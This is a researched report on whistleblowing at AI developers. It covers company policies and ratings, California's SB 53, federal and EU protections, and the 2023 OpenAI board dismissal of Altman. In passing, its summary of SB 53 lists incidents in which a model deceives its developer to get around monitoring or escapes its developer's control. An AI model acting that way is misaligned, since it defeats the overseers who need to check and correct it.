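Other large developers have published much less than OpenAI, so outsiders depend on what those companies tell the Future of Life Institute. The scores below are the institute's averages for policy quality, which combine published documents with survey answers.

| Company | What it has published | Winter 2025 score | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
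| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy, only a general statement about protections | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Not graded | Not graded |

Google DeepMind told the institute in 2025 that its policy was public and linked to Google's Code of Conduct, adding that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute did not accept the code as a public whistleblowing policy. The code lists ways to raise a concern, forbids retaliation, and covers employees, contractors and other outside workers. In the survey, Google DeepMind said its protections cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns and misleading statements about what its AI can do. It reported no changes in 2026.

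Google scored higher than OpenAI even though the institute gave Google 2 out of 10 for how easily staff can find its policy. Outsiders have to take most of Google's answers on trust, whereas they can check OpenAI's text line by line and find its gaps, as AIWI did. AIWI also cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

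Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only large US developer not to answer the institute's survey in 2025. Meta answered in 2026 and its score rose, probably in large part because it had told the institute more. Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but only its own personnel can read it. The company said it was also developing a procedure for AI staff to report, anonymously if they wish, breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework or catastrophic dangers. All such reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer is presumably responsible for the models that staff would be complaining about, and Meta's description of the procedure does not mention the board. The institute also thought that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director undermined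 its reasonable scores.

xAI's answers changed a good deal within a few months. In summer 2025 it told the institute that HR oversaw reports, that investigators needed management's approval to begin and that staff could not report anonymously. By winter, its compliance and legal department was in charge and could investigate without approval, and staff could report anonymously, though the policy specified no technical measures to hide their identity. But xAI's list of covered concerns had shrunk. In summer it had included safety concerns that break no specific rule, and in winter it included only breaches of law. xAI had also named five forbidden forms of retaliation in summer and named none in winter. It may have rewritten the policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as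 capabilities grow* (2026), so nobody outside can tell.

Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index, so it has no survey answers to compare. The institute names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes yearly figures. Those figures presumably cover the whole company, so they would not show how many AI researchers raised a safety concern or what happened to them.

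### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI and its allies began a campaign for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI, called publication a first step, to be followed by information on how well the policies work. On AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, a company reaches Level 1 when outsiders can read its full policy. Level 2 requires evidence of results, including how many people who reported concerns later left the company.

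OpenAI had reached Level 1 before the campaign started, and Anthropic published its noncompliance procedure about five months after it began. As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, xAI or the French developer Mistral. AIWI's ratings did not change between August 2025 and June 2026, and they gave Anthropic a "No" at Level 1. AIWI may not have updated the page, or it may have decided that a procedure covering one company policy was not enough. It rated every company "No" at Level 2.

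During about a year of campaigning, one more company, Anthropic, published its whistleblowing policy, and it also had California's new statute to consider. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists publishing the whistleblowing policy on a company's website as an example of good practice.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter after it approached the company's employees. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That argument has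 some force when an employee hands over documents, but very little against publishing a policy, which describes procedures and contains no technical information.

Staff may care more about a policy's results than its text. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, which found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an AI company would have little reason to be embarrassed by a high number of reports.

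### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Evidence from AI company employees is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier developers, and reported that a large share did not know of their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One former insider said managers automatically learned when an employee had taken whistleblowing training. If that is accurate, employees could draw their managers' attention just by learning how the channel works.

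AIWI also quotes an anonymous survey in which one respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, how it chose them, or which companies they worked for, so the answers show that some insiders have these fears but not how common they are.

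AIWI designed a more formal survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes about five minutes and an optional extension about ten. The questions cover which concerns staff are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. In June 2026 the survey was still taking responses, and AIWI had not published results or a sample size.

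The survey's design protects respondents but somewhat weakens the data. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and the survey collects no IP addresses. To screen out impostors, AIWI relies on how it recruits people, small questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. It also says that it will not compare companies, so the results may not show whether OpenAI's staff trust the Integrity Line more than Meta's staff trust their own company's channel. People who respond to a whistleblowing charity are also more likely than their colleagues to have a concern already.

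A company could get better figures by surveying its whole staff. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice to run at least one anonymized survey in which 70 percent or more of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the developers it graded appears to have published one.

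## Legal protection for a report to the board compared with a report to a regulator

An employee who does not trust her company's promise not to retaliate has to rely on the law. Each US whistleblower statute protects only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. Lawyers call a report that meets all these conditions a protected disclosure. A statute's recipients usually include regulators but may not include directors, even when they include managers.

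In a hypothetical case, a researcher in San Francisco tests models for a large AI developer. The company has promised in its published safety framework to test the final version of every model for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, but it releases a model without running the test. The researcher writes to an outside director (one who does not work for the company) on the board's safety committee. Two weeks later the company dismisses her, citing poor performance.

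### What California law lets her report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, so breaking a promise made in that framework is a breach of California law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large frontier developer is one that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

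SB 53 gives the widest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the team that handles catastrophic risk. AIWI noted that OpenAI lets all staff use its anonymous channel for these concerns and took this as a sign that the company counts everyone as covered, but a court would not have to agree.

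The researcher tests for biological weapons risk, so she qualifies on almost any reading. A colleague in sales who heard about the skipped test probably doesn't. He can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for breaches of SB 53. If the report goes to an eligible recipient, the two laws combine as follows.

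| What the employee reports | Protection for a covered employee | Protection for any other employee |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the published framework, or of another law | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of an internal policy with no legal force | No | No |
| Danger of a catastrophe, with no breach | Yes | No |
| Smaller danger, with no breach | No | No |

Her report belongs in the first row, but it would move if the promise to run the test appeared only in an internal manual, because breaking the promise would then violate only company policy. The report could still belong in the first row if the company had publicly stated that it ran the test, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about the management of catastrophic risk. The company could answer that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

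Legal protection also depends on the wording of the framework. For example, an employee who reports a missed goal from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap may not be reporting a breach, since those goals are not firm commitments. A developer that weakens the commitments in its framework therefore reduces the number of reports that the law protects. SB 53 allows such changes, but the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

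Reporting a danger when nobody has broken a rule is harder. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
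- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that nobody can know in advance whether a new kind of risk will injure 49 people or 51, and that this uncertainty will keep employees quiet. It also points out that the definition excludes harm directed by a human, whatever its scale, apart from weapons. If the engineer whose company skipped a hacking test feared that the new model would help human criminals break into computers, SB 53 wouldn't cover that danger, and she would have to show that the company had broken its framework.

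Concerns about ordinary products get even less protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, child-safety concerns would rarely meet the threshold for a catastrophe, so someone in her position would need to point to a law that the launch would break. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, one of whom founded AIWI, argue that this is the general weakness of ordinary whistleblower law, because many of the risks that worry AI staff are not yet illegal.

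### Whether a director is an eligible recipient

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, "a person with authority over the covered employee", and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 has a similar list that also covers any government or law enforcement agency, but neither list mentions directors.

An outside director is not an employee, so the researcher has to argue that he is a person with authority over her. She has a decent case, because the board supervises the chief executive and, through him, everyone else, and the legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally. The company would reply that a board acts collectively and that a single outside director can't instruct or dismiss her. A court might well side with her, but it would rule only after she had lost her job.

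Oddly, she would be legally safer complaining to the chief executive about his own decision than to an independent director, because the chief executive plainly has authority over her. She could reduce the risk by copying her manager into the message to the director, since the manager is an eligible recipient. But the people whose decision she is questioning would then learn of her complaint at the same time as the board.

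### The internal process that SB 53 requires

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors.

That phrase helps the reporter, because totals alone would not seem to satisfy a duty to share the disclosures themselves. A company might still claim that a one-line summary of each report is enough.

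The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, though it may still do so. An employee who wants to keep a report from an executive therefore has to accuse him of wrongdoing. A report that a test was missing, with no mention of who approved the release, would go to the approving executive with the rest of the quarter's reports.

LawAI identifies several other weaknesses. The process must be "reasonable", but SB 53 does not define the word, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. The statute sets no confidentiality rules and does not prohibit a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she has a retaliation claim only if she also had reasonable cause to believe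 it. If she reports an honest suspicion on thin evidence and the company identifies and dismisses her, SB 53 may give her no remedy, although she used the channel correctly.

The process protects the researcher more firmly than a letter to a director would, since whoever investigates her report will normally be an eligible recipient. But her report might take up to three months to reach the board, and the model would be on the market by then.

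### Proving that the report caused the dismissal

The burden of proof in SB 53 favors employees. The researcher first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. A good review from the previous quarter would help, as would an email from her manager complaining that she had gone to the board. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. It would struggle to do that with a performance file it began after her letter.

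She can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the order put her back on the payroll, her shares might keep vesting during the case, which could matter more to her than damages years later. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

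LawAI puts the state's civil penalty for violating whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation, so a company could face a penalty 100 times larger for skipping the test than for punishing the researcher who reported it. The researcher could, however, also sue for her losses. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for having no proper limitation period or set of remedies of its own. This criticism is a little harsh because the remedies elsewhere in the Labor Code also apply, but an employee does have to look in several sections to find all her rights.

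Both laws protect employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often use to probe their models for weaknesses and run safety evaluations. To be protected, a contractor who did the researcher's job would have to persuade a court that she was really an employee.

### Going to the Attorney General or to a journalist

If the researcher had written to the Attorney General instead of the director, the recipient would have been indisputably eligible. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and it exempts their reports from public records requests. But LawAI found no requirement that the state keep a reporter's identity confidential. It also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

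The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company broke its framework. If the employee's report described a danger but no breach, he would have no clear mandate to intervene. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers, has no clear power to make a company change its plans. Even if there were a breach, a penalty would come after the event, whereas a director on a committee that can delay releases, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, could act beforehand. Californian law is therefore clearest about reports to the Attorney General, the recipient least likely to get the test run in time.

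A journalist is not an eligible recipient under SB 53 or section 1102.5. If the researcher had given a reporter the same account, the company could have dismissed her for breaking confidentiality, and neither law would have protected her. LawAI notes that SB 53 has no express exception even for imminent danger.

The California Attorney General's first annual report on disclosures by covered employees should provide some evidence on the use of the state channel. It is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports. The report will contain anonymized, aggregated information on the disclosures that his office has reviewed. It will not include reports that stayed inside companies, and it need not include disclosures by staff outside the "covered" group.

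### Federal law

Federal protection for a report to a director depends on whether it is about investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It covers internal reports to a supervisor or to someone working for the employer who has authority to investigate misconduct. Anthropic's staff have been able to use it at least since the company went public in November 2026.

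A company could commit securities fraud if it knowingly and falsely told investors that it runs a safety test on every model, but skipping the test is not securities fraud in itself. The researcher would therefore have a stronger claim to protection if she wrote "we have told shareholders that we run a test which we skipped" than if she wrote only that the test was missing. The director's role may also matter, because a member of the audit committee, which handles accounting complaints, fits the description of someone with authority to investigate more easily than a member of a safety committee does.

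The Supreme Court made these cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank, told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research, and UBS later dismissed him. The court held unanimously that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer intended to retaliate. This would help the researcher if her manager bore her no grudge but sincerely considered her disruptive, since the letter to the board may be why he saw her that way.

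The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay, but it does not protect someone who reports only inside the company. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), in which an executive had complained to senior management but not to the SEC. If the researcher tells only a director and the company dismisses her, she has no Dodd-Frank claim over that dismissal, even if she reports to the SEC afterward.

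Neither act protects someone who reports a danger to the public that is unrelated to investors. AI staff have no federal statute like the one that protects nuclear plant workers who report such dangers.

### Bills in Congress, and other states

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, and Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

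The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, adds that the bill covers reports to an employee's own boss and provides for reinstatement and double back pay. A report to an outside director would presumably raise the same question as in California.

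The researcher's case would fall partly into a gap in the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, that the bill would leave out employees who report violations of state AI law. Breaking a framework violates state law, so she would have to present the skipped test as a failure to deal with a specific danger, which is harder to show than a missing test. They also warned that the bill could leave out evaluators under contract to test models, presumably because many of them work for outside firms rather than the developer.

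Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken her position. It is one of 11 bills that sponsors split from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft from June that had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act sets safety rules for the largest developers. It would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to a sponsor's office cited in Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress overrode SB 53's framework duty and did not replace it, the researcher's report would no longer describe a breach of law, and section 1102.5 would stop protecting it too. Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the effort, hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

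Researchers in New York would have better protection in some respects. The state's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI reads it as protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law was broken and only one person is in danger. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to leave whistleblowing to that general statute. An amendment to Illinois's general whistleblower law, in effect from 2025, names board members among the people who can receive a protected report. The law is therefore clearer in Illinois than in California that a director can be the recipient.

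### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that member states write into their own laws. It has three tiers, which are the employer's internal channel, a public authority, and public disclosure. An employee may go straight to the authority without telling the employer first. Public disclosure, which includes talking to a journalist, has conditions, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarizes them for its European staff. The law may protect an employee who goes public in any of these circumstances:

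- She has already reported to the company or an authority, and neither took appropriate action in the time the law allows.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- She reasonably believes that the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone would hide or destroy the evidence.

The Directive covers breaches of listed areas of EU law, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. If the researcher worked in Paris, reporting that the company had broken its own framework would not be enough, because that alone is not a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so skipping a biological weapons test could well breach the Act. The Directive does not require countries to protect reports of a danger that involves no breach. Some countries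 go further, and Irish law, as OpenAI summarizes it, also covers actions that endanger health, safety or the environment.

Legal protection for her letter to the director is again uncertain. The Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel and have an impartial person or department follow up reports. OpenAI has given that role to Compliance. A letter that bypasses the channel may not count as an internal report, depending on national law. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is a clearer alternative because people can use its online tool to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously.

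In other ways the European rules are more generous than California's. They protect contractors, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers, and LawAI notes that they also cover a whistleblower's relatives, while SB 53 does not. Couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, so fear of retaliation against a partner could easily keep someone from reporting. If a European employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had another, justified reason.

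### The claim that over 90 percent of retaliation cases involve internal reporters

The law protects a report to a regulator more firmly than a report to the board, and campaigners often use a statistic to argue that internal reporting is also more dangerous. AIWI warns staff that raising concerns internally "may actually increase" their risk, citing research by Kohn and others as finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

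The figure does not establish that, because it leaves out how many people reported through each channel. Suppose 1,000 employees report internally and companies retaliate against 46 of them, while 20 go only to a regulator and companies retaliate against 4. Internal reporters would make up 46 of the 50 cases, or 92 percent, but their risk would be 4.6 percent, against 20 percent for those who went to a regulator. Most people who see something wrong tell a manager first, so internal reporters would make up most of any list of retaliation cases even if internal reporting were safer.

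The SEC figures that AIWI cited when it reviewed Anthropic's procedure come a little closer to a comparison, because they give the share of internal reporters in both successful cases (75 percent) and retaliation cases (95 percent). If the two groups of cases were comparable, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of people who went only to the SEC. But the groups are not really comparable, because successful cases are a small and unusual sample of all reports. Going only to the SEC helps keep a report from the employer, but that advantage shrinks in a field where only eight people might know about a skipped test.

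Case counts also omit people without a legal claim. An AI researcher fired for saying that a safety threshold was too high would usually have no claim, so she would not appear in the data.

AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious is sound even without the statistic. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, goes further and advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. That may be right for fraud that has already happened, but when the concern is a test that the company could still run before a release, avoiding internal channels would mean not telling the people who can act soonest.

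### Protection by recipient

The table covers three cases in which the researcher reports that the company broke its published framework: she works in California, for a listed US company, or in an EU member state.

| Recipient | California (SB 53 and section 1102.5) | Federal law | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Only if she alleges fraud on investors or a breach of SEC rules (section 806) | Uncertain unless the manager is part of the official channel |
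| Official internal channel | Yes, if she had reasonable cause for her belief | Same as for a manager, if the person handling it can investigate | Yes, if the skipped test may breach the AI Act |
| Outside director | Arguable, and safer if she copies in her manager | Arguable, on the same condition about content | Uncertain outside the official channel |
| State Attorney General or EU authority | Yes | No | Yes, if the skipped test may breach the AI Act |
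| SEC | Yes | Yes, on the same condition about content (section 806 and Dodd-Frank) | Not applicable |
| Journalist | No | No | Only in the limited circumstances for public disclosure |

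## OpenAI, 2023: executives and staff take concerns directly to directors

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, the company had not yet opened its Integrity Line or published a procedure for raising concerns. The evidence against him had reached the directors through private conversations and a long memo. Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit over OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure, brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs a competitor. A federal jury in Oakland sided with OpenAI and Altman on May 18, 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

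### The memo

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors, meaning they were not employees. Sutskever was therefore both an employee reporting a concern and a director with a vote on how to respond.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). He had not spoken with her often that year. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that after some discussions the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, though it may have come from all three directors.

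Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He did not send Altman the memo because he believed Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions with the directors. Fearing a leak, he used a form of disappearing email. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

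Accounts differ on how long Sutskever spent collecting evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he testified at trial to spending about a year. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that it took months. In the deposition he said only that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of those who remained were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. He therefore seems to have waited for the board's membership to change before raising a concern serious enough to justify dismissing the chief executive.

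### What Mira Murati supplied

Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had first raised concerns through management. In a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman himself, she complained of constant changes of priority and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she later gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's time running Y Combinator, a startup investor. One section of the memo was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback".

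The allegation closest to a safety concern was about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel, and that she did not believe this was true. The memo included the episode, but Sutskever had not checked it with Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and admitted he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

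Much of the memo had the same weakness. Sutskever named people the directors could question, but he knew of no one who had done so. He said he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Gold and Delouya wrote that when Musk's lawyer raised the accusations of dishonesty at the trial, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them.

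Murati and the directors also disagreed over what to do about her evidence. She testified that her criticisms were "completely management related", that she had wanted Altman to stay and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Field and to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites an Atlantic article reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI that matches people across all subjects. She may have doubted Altman and still thought that dismissing him would wreck the company.

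### What the directors learned late

The independent directors already had reasons to distrust what management told them. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to "the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about it. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but on this point her account matches Toner's.

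In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner added that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he stood to gain nothing from it.

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal described two examples in 2025. In the first, Altman told the directors that the safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. In the second, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India before the panel had reviewed it. Altman and Brockman did not mention this at a board meeting of about six hours, and one of the independent directors heard about it when an employee stopped him in the hallway on his way out.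 Microsoft at first denied that the tests used OpenAI's models, then confirmed in 2024 that they had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior review.

The hallway conversation is the closest this history comes to a report from an ordinary engineer. A director learned something that two executives on the board had left out, but only because the director and the employee happened to meet. An employee who worked in another building, or who assumed the board already knew, would have said nothing.

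OpenAI disputes the conclusion Toner draws from these events. After her 2024 interview, Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He pointed to an outside review that found concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal.

### The dismissal and the staff letter

On November 16, 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI's announcement the next day said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

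Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter by the end of Monday, November 20, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so the threat was credible. In the letter, quoted by The Guardian, the employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

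Murati was the first to sign the letter. Sutskever signed too, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported, although he was one of the directors whose resignation it demanded. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the evidence for the board's decision, and they were now asking the board to reverse it.

Toner blames Murati for part of the collapse. She testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati responded that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about its reasons. She feared the company would fall apart.

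The directors could hardly publish their best examples without exposing Murati, and most of the 747 people who signed the letter had presumably never seen the memo. Confidentiality protects the person who reports, but it can leave a board unable to defend acting on the report. A board that expects to act on confidential evidence probably needs to agree with its sources beforehand on what it may say in public.

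### Who lost their positions

Altman returned within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, who had probably asked for the screenshots, kept his seat and later joined the Safety and Security Committee. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

Toner and McCauley lost their board seats because of how they had used their authority as directors, and Sutskever lost his after voting with them, so this was not simply retaliation against people who reported a concern. Murati returned as chief technology officer and later left to found her own company. Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the board's actions, left in 2024 and kept a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $7 billion when he testified. He said he had not worried about losing his equity during the crisis, which few employees could say.

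The consequences fell mainly on the directors who received the report. A director who now receives a serious complaint about a popular chief executive knows that staff and investors may side with the executive, and that the person who complained may change sides. That could make directors more cautious about acting on complaints, even if staff keep making them.

### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a short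 timeline, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

The criticism of the process matches Sutskever's testimony that it was rushed. The finding about safety is harder to assess because OpenAI released a summary but not the evidence. Zilis testified that she was most troubled by her impression that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

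Some of the examples also concern both trust and safety. If an executive gives false information about whether a safety panel must review a model, directors have reason to distrust the executive, and the model might be released untested. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. By that account, the directors needed only to believe that they would not find out if a product was dangerous.

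With the findings, OpenAI announced several changes to its governance, including the anonymous hotline that became the Integrity Line.

### What a formal channel would have changed

A hotline of that kind would probably not have suited Sutskever. He went around management because he thought the chief executive would suppress the discussions, and hotline staff are usually part of management too. The legal department also had a conflict, since one of the memo's allegations depended on what its lawyers had advised. A channel for such complaints would have had to go to the independent directors and bypass everyone who reported to Altman.

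Such a channel could have improved the evidence. An investigator hired by the independent directors could have asked Kwon what he told Altman, obtained the safety panel's records, and then put the allegations to Altman. That would have addressed most of the later criticism of the process. But more people would also have known, and Sutskever feared a leak with good reason, because Altman could have used the time to rally staff and investors before the vote.

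A channel might also have delivered the concern earlier and in a smaller form. Murati wrote down her complaints more than a year before Altman's dismissal. If the directors had seen them then, they could have asked other executives for regular reports or told Altman to correct specific practices. By the time they had the full memo, they treated the decision as a choice between keeping Altman and removing him. The safety committee can now delay a release, which gives directors a milder step in disputes about a particular model, but not when they doubt an executive's honesty.

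The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and used it, but nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. No procedure would have given the directors the support they lacked. The episode also cannot show whether a formal channel would have helped an engineer with no seat on the board, because Sutskever was a cofounder who could talk to directors whenever he liked. When they asked for more information, he had a colleague at the top of the company who could provide it.

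### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

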